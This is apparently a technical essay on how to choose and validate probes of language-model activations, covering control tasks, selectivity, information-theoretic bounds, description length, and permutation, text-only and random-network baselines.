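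A comparison with an untrained network shows the same thing more clearly. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. An MLP probe scored 97.1% on that network's output and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone shows no benefit from training. But the probe's selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the trained layer, so it reached nearly the same accuracy on the trained layer with less access to word identity. Hewitt and Liang infer that it must have relied on something ELMo had learned. The blog post makes a weaker claim about the two trained layers, that the numbers are consistent with the word-identity explanation but do not confirm it.

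### How much of the control accuracy is the probe's doing

If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be the same whatever network the activations came from. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the control task on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used a logistic regression probe, an MLP probe and their own method, which has no separate classifier and instead trains a prefix of artificial input vectors to make the frozen model output the tag itself.

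| Method | Real tags, trained | Control, trained | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 35.76 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the weights were random. On the trained model, prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.80, which would make it the most prone to learning the task by itself. But on the random model, its accuracy on the real tags was only 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always giving the most common tag. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

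Hewitt and Liang could accept most of this. The control task, as they describe it, already requires the probe to identify the word from the activation, and their comparison of layers depends on this being easier in some layers than in others. Because the labels are random, the network can't have learned the mapping from words to tags, but its activations can still contain the information needed to identify the word.

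Selectivity is hard to interpret as a measure of the probe alone. When a researcher compares layers or networks, a difference in selectivity may reflect how clearly each encodes word identity. Comparing a linear probe and an MLP on the same activations is safer, since both start with the same information. The MLP might still read word identity better because the network encodes it nonlinearly, in which case some of its extra accuracy on the control task would not come from memorization. The figures from Li and colleagues don't show how large this effect is, because their logistic regression used only the last layer of GPT-2 while their MLP used a learned mixture of layers.

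High control accuracy shows that a probe can memorise word labels, but not that it did so on the real task. An MLP that can memorise thousands of labels may still have found the real tags by a simple rule. In Hewitt and Liang's tagging results, the linear probe's selectivity exceeds the MLP's by 21.5 points, and all of that difference comes from the control task. This is a reason to distrust the MLP's extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task, but it does not show that they came from memorising.

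### Selectivity has no fixed scale

Other choices in the design of a control also affect selectivity. For a task on pairs of words, *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) assigned a random label to every pair of word types. There are more pairs than words, so this control is harder to memorise than the usual one, and the same probe will look more selective on it. Hewitt and Liang's control for parents has only three rules and seems easy by comparison. This may be why selectivity there could be negative, and it means zero is not a natural dividing line between good and bad probes.

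Training time also matters. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, found that an MLP probe on the language model RoBERTa reached 96% accuracy on real tags and 63% on the control, a selectivity of 33. That is far above the 4.5 of Hewitt and Liang's MLP, but they used 17 tags instead of 45 and stopped training the control probe after as many steps as the real one had needed. A probe may need longer to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels than to learn a general rule. If so, equal training time lowers control accuracy, and the selectivity of 33 reflects how much the probe memorised in that time rather than how much it could memorise. Either limiting the control probe's training time or letting it train for longer can be reasonable, as long as the researcher reports the choice and treats both probe families alike.

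### Selectivity needs its own interval

Selectivity is the difference between two estimates, and both have errors. Suppose a probe scores 0.90 on the real task and 0.70 on the control, each on 200 test examples. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

*√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.70 × 0.30/200) ≈ 0.039*,

so the selectivity of 0.20 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.28. Comparing the selectivity of two probes involves four accuracies, and the interval is wider still unless the errors partly cancel.

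For word-level controls, this formula usually understates the uncertainty. Every occurrence of "the" has the same control label, so a probe that gets it wrong once will tend to get it wrong hundreds of times, and the test tokens are not independent. The result also depends on which random labels the words were assigned. The remedy is to draw the control labels several times, train a probe on each set and report the spread. Hewitt and Liang give no intervals. The difference between 26.0 and 4.5 is too large for that to matter, but the drop from 4.5 to 4.1 under dropout could easily be due to chance.

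*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of better reporting. It studies networks trained on artificial sequence tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even, and its control swaps whole series of labels between sequences. With ten shuffles and three training runs of the network, average control accuracy on the odd-even task stayed between 0.498 and 0.502 (chance is 0.500). Probes trained on the real labels scored at least 0.9997.

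### Labels that belong to whole sentences

Control tasks have a serious problem when the property being probed is truth, because truth is a property of a whole statement. Words recur, so a probe can learn a random label for "dog" in training and apply it to test sentences. In a dataset like the 1,000 statements about cities, each statement occurs only once. If a researcher gives each statement a random label, nothing a probe learns in training will help on the test set, and its held-out accuracy will be at chance whether it is a linear probe or a very large MLP. Selectivity would then be the real accuracy minus a constant. Barez and colleagues describe the control task simply as assigning random labels to inputs, and a reader who followed that description for statements would get this uninformative version.

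*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) illustrates the result for a label with three classes. With shuffled labels, accuracy averaged 0.332 across 13 models, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. Such a test can catch a leak between training and test data, but it does not measure the probe's capacity. Accuracy on the training data wouldn't measure it either, since even a linear probe can usually fit random labels there.

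One solution is to assign the random labels to something that does recur, such as position in the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They copied each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled it by whether the model then answered correctly. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by inferring the position. To check for this, they built one control that gives each position a random label and keeps it the same for all questions. A second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes the link between label and question.

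On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had a mean AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, against 0.615 for the random position labels and 0.552 for the shuffled ones. Position therefore explains only a small part of the score. Mehrafarin and Konstas also report that selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 probes (25 tasks on each of two models). The lowest selectivity was 0.042, which could be due to chance, because that probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.053 across data splits.

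Researchers could adapt the idea to the city statements by drawing a random label for each country and giving it to every statement that names the country. This would measure how well a linear probe and an MLP memorise countries. It would be useful only if a probe could plausibly use the country as a shortcut to the truth label, and there are many other possible shortcuts. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, truth in natural text is mixed up with style, topic and how often a claim appears in print. No single attribute of a statement is the obvious basis for assigning random labels, as word type is in tagging.

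*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* takes the stricter position that control tasks do not apply to sentence-level labels. It instead compares its news-topic probes with probes on an untrained recurrent network.

For truth probes, a common substitute for control tasks is to train the probe on one set of statements and test it on another with different wording and subject matter. Details memorised from the first set should help little on the second. Garg checked this with text-only classifiers. Trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, they scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97. Trained on city statements with and without "not" and tested on negated translations, the text classifiers scored 0.50 and the probes 0.96 to 0.99. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that truth probes trained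 on factual statements also work on multiple-choice questions and summaries.

Transfer tests something different from selectivity. Memorisation is unlikely to explain a high score on new material, whatever the probe's capacity, so the objection to complex probes largely doesn't apply to an MLP that transfers as well as a linear probe. A low score is harder to interpret, because the probe may have memorised its training set or the network may encode truth differently in the new text.

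Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the worry behind all these controls. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they call Hewitt and Liang's choice between a network that encodes the structure and a probe that learned the task a "false dichotomy". They argue that a probe can learn the task from the activations only if the activations contain the information, so learning the task is the same as finding the information.

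## The case for the most accurate probe: information in the representation

Pimentel and colleagues define probing as an attempt to measure how much information the activations hold about a label. A linear probe can underestimate this amount, so a researcher with that goal should use the best-performing probe available, however complex it is.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore object to control tasks. Memorising is a large part of knowing a language (vocabulary is the obvious case), so they see no reason to penalise a probe for it. Hewitt and Liang had criticised the MLP for its mistakes on names ending in *s*. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP, the more complex probe, made fewer mistakes overall, so it gives a less misleading picture of the network.

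### Why every probe gives a lower bound

Write *T* for the label and *R* for the activation. The entropy *H(T)* is the average number of bits it takes to specify the label, which is 1 bit if half the statements are true. The conditional entropy *H(T|R)* is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that has seen the activation. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

*I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)*.

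Nobody knows the ideal predictor's probabilities *p*, so the researcher uses a probe's probabilities *q* instead. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ *q*(correct label) over new examples. Since −log₂ *q* = −log₂ *p* + log₂(*p/q*), taking averages gives

*cross-entropy = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)*.

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the ideal ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least as large as *H(T|R)*, and therefore

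*I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy*.

Suppose the label entropy is 1 bit, and the cross-entropy is 0.45 bits for the linear probe and 0.40 bits for the MLP. The activations then hold at least 0.55 bits of information about truth according to the linear probe, and at least 0.60 according to the MLP. Both lower bounds are correct, but the MLP's is more informative. Neither probe gives an upper bound, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.60 bits to the full 1 bit of label entropy.

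The bound applies to cross-entropy on new examples. A researcher has to estimate this cross-entropy on held-out data, and the estimate has sampling error.

The most accurate probe does not always give the tightest bound. A probe that always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 and is right 90% of the time has a cross-entropy of 0.68 bits, for a bound of 0.32. A probe that is right only 85% of the time but always states a probability of 0.85 has a cross-entropy of 0.61 bits and a better bound of 0.39. Random forests need particular care because a forest's cross-entropy is infinite if every tree gives the correct label a probability of zero on even one held-out statement.

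### A measurement with a known answer

Pimentel and colleagues themselves raise a serious difficulty with this approach. Computing on data cannot add information about a label, a theorem known as the data-processing inequality. A network computes its activations from the text, so they can hold no more information about the label than the text does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one can in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so they hold exactly as much information about the label as the text.

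The text of each of the 1,000 city statements determines whether it is true, so the text contains the full 1 bit of information about its truth. The activations must also contain 1 bit, as long as they differ for every statement. A perfect probe would therefore measure 1 bit for any such network, and the researcher could have known this without training a probe. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that perfect probes would teach us about language but not about the network.

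The assumption that different texts give different activations seems to hold. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for the last token's final activation in standard decoder-only language models, which read text from left to right. The result holds with probability one for random initial weights and after any finite number of training steps. They also found no two texts with the same activation in billions of tests on six models. The proof does not cover some models, such as those that round their numbers to save memory. Where the proof applies, an untrained network holds as much information about truth as a trained one.

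To recover the text in practice, however, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built runs candidate tokens through the model and compares the results with the activations at every position. A probe with 800 labelled examples cannot do this.

This limitation showed up when Pimentel and colleagues probed BERT, a language model, for parts of speech in eleven languages. They compared it with fastText, which gives each word a single vector whatever its context. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs and kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy. BERT's activations reveal the word, so in theory they cannot hold less information than fastText's vectors. But in six languages the estimate for BERT was no higher than for fastText, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting the probes with limited data.

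Each of these estimates is a lower bound, so the difference between two of them does not bound the difference between the true values. Using the best available probe therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison between two networks. Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract, but they do not attempt one.

### Control tasks in the same terms

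Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rearranging the same equations:

*cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)*.

Cross-entropy can be low because the activations contain a lot of information about the property or because the probe is close to the ideal predictor. Zhu and Rudzicz equate these two causes with Hewitt and Liang's two explanations of a high score, that the network encodes the property or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues could accept the equation and still call the distinction a false dichotomy.

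In the equation, *H(T)* and *I(T;R)* are the same for a linear probe and an MLP that take the same activations as input, so the gap of 0.05 bits in the example comes entirely from the KL term. The gap measures how much closer the MLP came to the ideal predictor. It does not mean that the network holds 0.05 bits of separate, nonlinear information.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compare selectivity with the criterion that Pimentel and colleagues used on BERT. The control for selectivity replaces the labels with random ones. Pimentel and colleagues' control replaces the activations with less informative vectors, and they call the resulting difference in information the gain. If both criteria use cross-entropy, the error in each is the KL term on the real task minus the KL term on the control, and selectivity's error also includes a constant. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two criteria are equivalent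 when the controls are perfectly random.

The proof requires the control labels to be independent of the activations. They are not independent in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because the activation usually reveals the word, so the control score depends heavily on how well the probe memorises.

The experiments give the claim little support. Zhu and Rudzicz scored over 10,000 probe settings on both criteria in English, French and Spanish. The rank correlations between selectivity and gain were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly, at between 0.06 and 0.18. But with correlations this low, a researcher would often choose a different probe depending on the criterion.

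### Usable information

If unlimited probes give the same answer for every network, the obvious remedy is to say which probes are allowed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a family of predictors *V* can use as

*I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)*.

*H_V(T|R)* is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family *V* can reach with the activation, and *H_V(T)* is the lowest without it. The difference, *H_V(T)* − *H_V(T|R)*, is ordinary mutual information if *V* contains every possible predictor, and the information that a linear probe can use if *V* contains only linear probes.

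Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It holds the same mutual information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain text. The earlier product label, which is true when two features match, is another example. The best logistic regression on the two features has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is zero, while an MLP can use the full bit. If the network's next layer stores the product in a separate coordinate, the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction between total and usable information when it compares networks.

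The gap between probes is then a difference in how much information they can use. In the running example, a linear probe can use about 0.55 bits and an MLP about 0.60. If the MLP family includes every linear probe, it can use at least as much information as the linear family, even when a particular MLP scores lower on held-out data. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information become more reliable with more data, but the guarantee is weaker for richer families. With 800 statements, an estimate for an MLP with a million parameters could be well below the amount of information the family can use.

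In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this theory to answer the problem with mutual information. A representation that gave every sentence its own arbitrary number would hold as much mutual information about any property as BERT does, yet BERT is plainly more useful. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong target for probing, whereas Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing makes little sense. For Hewitt and colleagues, choosing a probe family means hypothesizing about the form in which the network encodes the property.

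Their own method gives the probe both the activation and a baseline, such as the vector for the word alone, and subtracts the score of a probe that has only the baseline. The difference measures what the activation adds, without penalizing it for information that the baseline already provides. Using linear probes throughout, they applied the method to a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open, whether ELMo's second layer encodes part of speech less well than its first. With separate probes for layer and baseline, the layers' advantage over word vectors fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With the new method, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent deficit therefore came from word information that was harder for a probe to extract from that layer.

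Usable information does not determine which probe family to choose. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes giving the probe the same architecture as the component of the network that reads the activation. The probe then measures the information that component could use, but does not show whether the component uses it. A network's final layer is often linear, so a linear probe matches it. A more complex component would justify a more complex probe.

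### Description length

Two probes can reach the same cross-entropy even if one needs ten times as much training data, and usable information ignores that difference. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include it by asking how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Their "online code" works as follows:

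1. Sender and receiver agree on a probe family, a training procedure, a random seed and a division of the data into blocks. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100%.
2. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* classes.
3. Both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. Each label costs −log₂ *q*(correct label) bits.
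5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label, and add up the bits.

No transmission actually takes place. The researcher trains a series of probes on growing amounts of data and computes

*L = t₁ log₂ K + Σ (size of next block × cross-entropy on it)*,

where *t₁* is the size of the first block. A probe family that learns the task from few examples gets a short code. Here is an invented example for the 800 training statements:

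| Labels sent | Linear, bits per label | Linear, total bits | MLP, bits per label | MLP, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.70 | 70 | 0.85 | 85 |
| 201–400 | 0.55 | 110 | 0.60 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 0.45 | 180 | 0.40 | 160 |
| All | | 460 | | 465 |

The MLP predicts the last block better, but it needs more data to do so, and its total code is slightly longer. Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits.

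Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's tagging data, with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's word vectors, which lie below its two recurrent layers, the MLP was less accurate on the real tags (93.7%) than on the random ones (96.3%). But the real tags had a shorter code, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random tags. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten MLP settings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the settings, but the random tags never had the shorter code.

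Code length was also more stable across random seeds. The first and second recurrent layers had accuracies of 97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another, which reversed their order. Their code lengths stayed in the same order and well apart. However, all ten settings in the comparison were MLPs, so the comparison doesn't show that a linear probe and an MLP would agree.

Voita and Titov also tried a "variational code", which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes unneeded units during training. For the real tags, 33 to 75 units remained in each hidden layer, compared with 137 to 481 for the random tags. The two codes gave similar results. *Pareto Probing*, discussed below, objects that such codes depend on which weights the researcher assumes in advance to be likely, and that a researcher could choose that assumption to favour a particular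 probe.

The online code avoids that assumption, but its length depends on how the researcher trains the probe. The code has no explicit penalty for complexity, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains. An MLP trained with a badly chosen learning rate will get a long code even if the property is easy to extract.

The result also depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) make this criticism of both mutual information and description length in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. In the invented example, suppose we added 800 statements and the linear probe and MLP continued to use 0.45 and 0.40 bits per label. The totals would be 820 bits for the linear probe and 785 for the MLP, which reverses the ranking. Whitney and colleagues propose instead fixing a target loss and measuring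 how hard it is to reach, for example by the number of examples needed.

Researchers still use online codes, sometimes in modified form. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, updates a single probe as new data arrives and mixes in older examples to avoid retraining on all the data. It combines the code with a control task, which uses random labels. Compared with sending the labels without a probe, the probe should shorten the code for the real labels but not for the random ones.

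### Accuracy against complexity

Description length combines performance and effort in one number. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) plots accuracy and probe complexity on separate axes. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the curve through these probes shows how much accuracy improves with each increase in complexity.

They argue that choosing by accuracy alone or by simplicity alone gives absurd results. The data-processing inequality rules out choosing by accuracy alone. Choosing by simplicity alone favours a code that only identifies the word, because the word usually determines its part of speech. In English, looking up each word's tag in the training data gives 86% accuracy. On part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, such a code and fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by the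 size of a linear probe's weights.

*Pareto Probing* measures the complexity of linear probes and MLPs on the same scale, by shuffling the training labels, retraining the probe and taking its accuracy on those same training examples. A word can have different labels in different places, unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control task. For each combination of language, representation and task, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues trained 50 probes with zero to five hidden layers, where zero means a linear probe.

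On part-of-speech labelling, probes with little ability to memorise were as accurate as those with a lot. On predicting the grammatical tree of a whole sentence, more complex probes were more accurate. The area under the curve of accuracy against complexity, called the Pareto hypervolume, was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText in English. In Marathi, it was 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText. *Pareto Probing* recommends publishing the curve along with the area, since the area alone doesn't show where the accuracy comes from.

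This measure of complexity works poorly for the 1,000 statements about cities, because an unpenalised linear probe and a large MLP would both get nearly the maximum complexity. The rank of the weight matrix doesn't help either, because a linear probe for a yes/no property has only one row of weights. A researcher could instead vary the penalty within each family of probes and plot accuracy against penalty strength, or collect many more statements.

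### Reporting several capacities

The two camps now disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hewitt and Liang accept MLPs for tasks on which they are clearly more accurate. Pimentel first recommended the best probe and later plotted a range of probes, and Hewitt and colleagues decline to name a correct probe family. All these positions are compatible with reporting a linear probe and at least one nonlinear probe, with the accuracy and held-out cross-entropy of each.

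A single probe of intermediate complexity is less useful. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* chose a 50-unit MLP to balance simplicity and complexity, so we can't tell from its scores whether a linear probe would have done as well or a larger MLP would have done better.

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tests whether language models and vision-language models encode directions and angles. It tried both linear and MLP probes before settling on linear ones. The MLP probes raised the overall accuracy but led to the same conclusions, which is a good reason to trust conclusions about which models or layers encode the property better. The amount that can be decoded still depends on the probe. In the running example, 0.55 bits estimates what a linear probe can use, and a researcher who wants to say how much the activations hold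 in total should report "at least 0.60".

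## The case for testing against networks and inputs that lack the property

A figure such as 0.60 bits measures what a probe can decode, but a network that never learned anything about truth might give a similar figure. On the third view of probing, the choice of null hypothesis therefore matters more than the choice of probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should test a finding against explicit alternatives, for instance by applying the same analysis to the same architecture with random weights. A linear probe's 0.90 and an MLP's 0.99 are both informative if random networks give scores near 0.50, but neither is evidence of anything the network learned if random networks give the same two scores.

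Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest "dead salmon" false positives. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. Researchers can choose among several null hypotheses, each suited to a different question.

| Null | What it keeps | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | The mix of labels | The probe does better than always giving the most common answer |
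| Shuffled labels | The activations and the mix of labels | The labels have some relationship to the activations |
| Input-only baseline | The text and its labels | The activations predict the label better than the chosen features of the text |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The learned vector for each token | Training the layers above the embeddings made the label easier to decode |
| Fully random network | The architecture and the text | Training some part of the network made the label easier to decode |

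### Majority class and shuffled labels

Comparing a probe with the majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common label, needs no second experiment but can change the ranking of results. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) probed BERT for several grammatical properties. Their linear probe was right 93.5% of the time on named entities (names of people, places and so on) and 85.1% of the time on whether a word begins a phrase. The baseline would score 86.1% on the first task and 59.3% on the second. The probe therefore beat the baseline by only about 7 points on named entities, but by about 26 on phrase beginnings, where its accuracy was lower.

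Beating the majority class by a few points could still be luck. A label-shuffling test, also called a permutation test, measures how often luck would do as well:

1. Fit the probe on the real labels and record its held-out score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the statements, leave the activations alone, and repeat the whole procedure, including any choice of penalty or layer.
3. Do this *B* times and count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. Call this number *b*.

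The p-value is

*p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)*.

The 1 stands for the real labels. If the null hypothesis is true, they are one more random arrangement, so the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores and comes first with probability 1/(*B* + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can give, which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles, 0.0099 for 100 and 0.0050 for 200.

Many researchers use *b/B* instead, because it is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that an unlimited number of shuffles would give. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using it produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a test based on *b/B* rejects a true null hypothesis 2 times in 21 (9.5%). The error matters most when there are many tests. In their example, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene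 has any effect, about 30 of them will have a p-value of exactly zero, which will stay at zero after any correction for multiple tests.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added 1 is exact if all the shuffles differ from one another and from the real labels. In practice, researchers draw shuffles independently, so repeats are possible and the formula slightly overstates the p-value. The labels of 500 true and 500 false statements can be arranged in so many ways that the difference is negligible.

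*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) shows how little p-values at this minimum can distinguish between results. Zhao wrote 636 short sentences expressing states of mind from despair to compassion, each with a score from −5 to 5 and a place in one of seven ordered tiers. Linear probes predicted the scores and tiers from the representations of five models, which gave ten tests, each with 200 shuffles. No shuffle did as well as the real labels in any test, so all ten p-values were 1/201, or 0.00498.

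The probes differed considerably, with *R*² for the scores ranging from 0.632 to 0.791. *R*² is the share of variance explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. The p-values can't rank the models or show how strong any relationship is. More shuffles would lower the smallest possible p-value without changing *R*².

A rejection shows only that the labels have some relationship to the activations, which could run through sentence length, topic or vocabulary. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) probes a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts "derail" it into a divergent kind of response. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) reached 0.866, and from layer 16 onward the probe beat all 200 label shuffles. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that never produced these responses.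 The prompts that derail the large model are more ambiguous, and the small model represents ambiguity too. The paper attributes the 14-point difference between the models partly to something other than ambiguity, but acknowledges that the larger model may just represent the prompts in more detail.

A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can control for it by restricting the shuffling. Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled labels only among activations at the same position in the reasoning. This changed the null hypothesis from "the labels are unrelated to the activations" to "the labels are unrelated to the activations once we know the position".

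Shuffling the labels also doesn't test whether the probe computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses probes to predict the language model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. An attention probe, which learns how to combine activations from many tokens, had an accuracy of 88%, compared with 32% for a linear probe. With random labels, the attention probe did no better than chance. *Reasoning Theater* infers from this that the probe was reading out information and not performing extra computation, but a probe of any capacity would be at chance with random labels, as with the city statements.

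### Input-only baselines

An input-only baseline is a classifier that has no access to the network. The simplest kind uses a single number, such as the length of a response. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting when a language model makes things up, finds that length alone often matches or beats more complex detectors, because invented answers tend to be longer. A probe could also rely on length and still pass a shuffling test.

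*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) checked for length and then vocabulary as confounds in distinguishing prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for recalling a fact. The first version of the task compared mathematics problems with trivia questions, and length alone distinguished them with an accuracy of 0.965. Pairing prompts of nearly equal length left only 20 examples, so Nabi drew on more datasets and matched the two groups' overall length distributions, which gave 400 examples.

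| Classifier, after matching | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with random labels | 0.488 | 0.482 |
| Length alone | 0.648 | 0.665 |
| TF-IDF | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Linear probe | 0.998 | 1.000 |

TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts, with more weight on words that occur in few texts. The probe does very well compared with random labels, but it gets only about 15 more prompts right out of 400 than TF-IDF does. Nabi therefore claims only that the probe separates these two groups of prompts, not that it has found a general direction for reasoning.

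The advantage over vocabulary was larger in Zhao's study, where TF-IDF reached an *R*² of 0.444 for the scores, well below the models' range. A classifier with that *R*² would almost certainly have passed the shuffling test too, so the comparison with TF-IDF is more informative than that test.

For some properties, the activations add almost nothing to what features of the prompt already predict. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests a probe that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct. Depending on the subset of questions, the probe scored between 2.5 points below and 3.0 points above the best baseline that used only features of the prompt. These differences are within the variation between data splits. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, so a model need not represent it.

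The strength of the baseline also matters, so its capacity has to be considered, as the probe's does. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares a probe on a four-billion-parameter model with two classifiers that use the same features of the text. The probe had an AUROC of 0.814, boosted trees 0.778 and logistic regression 0.755. Using only logistic regression as the baseline would have overstated the activations' advantage, which was 0.059 over logistic regression but 0.035 over boosted trees. The interval for the smaller figure is 0.032 to 0.039, so the advantage is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the probe's score to the boosted trees' features raised their AUROC by 0.037. Like the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, this measures what the activations contribute beyond a baseline.

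Another way to separate the network from the vocabulary is to write test examples with misleading words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this with 220 queries and probes the language model Llama 3.1 8B for the kind of capability each query calls for. The probes were 79% accurate on the label that the wording targeted, while three text classifiers were about 62% accurate. One of the three used sentence embeddings from another trained model, which makes the result stronger than if the probes had only beaten classifiers based on word counts.

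*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires a probe to beat TF-IDF by at least 10 percentage points on one of its datasets. Setting a margin in advance keeps researchers from overstating a tiny difference, but no single margin suits every task. TF-IDF already had 96% accuracy in Nabi's case, so even a perfect probe would have missed this margin. When the baseline is that high, the researcher needs a harder dataset.

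### Random weights

A text classifier and a probe receive different inputs, so a difference in their performance could come from the form of the input. Probing a random network with the same architecture removes most of the difference in input form. The researcher feeds the random network the same text, takes activations from the same layer and position, and trains the same kind of probe on them.

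The version with trained embeddings randomises only the layers above them, but this can be done in several ways. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the input embeddings and the final normalisation, and draws the weights in between from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, which is usually 0.02 by default in these architectures. In one variant, the scaling factors inside the layers' normalisation steps stay at 1 and the biases at 0; in the other, these are random too. In most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so small random weights leave the embeddings largely intact and larger ones alter them more. A paper that compares a probe with "a random network" should therefore report how it drew the weights.

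If a trained network beats this null, the layers above the embeddings learned something that made the label easier to decode. Otherwise, the embeddings may account for the whole score. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. A probe on one encoder was right 82.5% of the time with pretrained word vectors, but only 61.4% of the time with word vectors that started out random and were trained only on the encoder's own task. Chance is 50%, so most of the first probe's accuracy above chance came from pretraining the word vectors, not from the encoder's task.

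A probe can beat chance even on a fully random network, where the embeddings are random too. Each token has its own random vector, so the average over a review depends on which words the review contains and how often. A linear probe can use that average much as a text classifier uses word counts. If a probe on the trained network beats this null, training made a difference somewhere in the network, possibly only in the embeddings.

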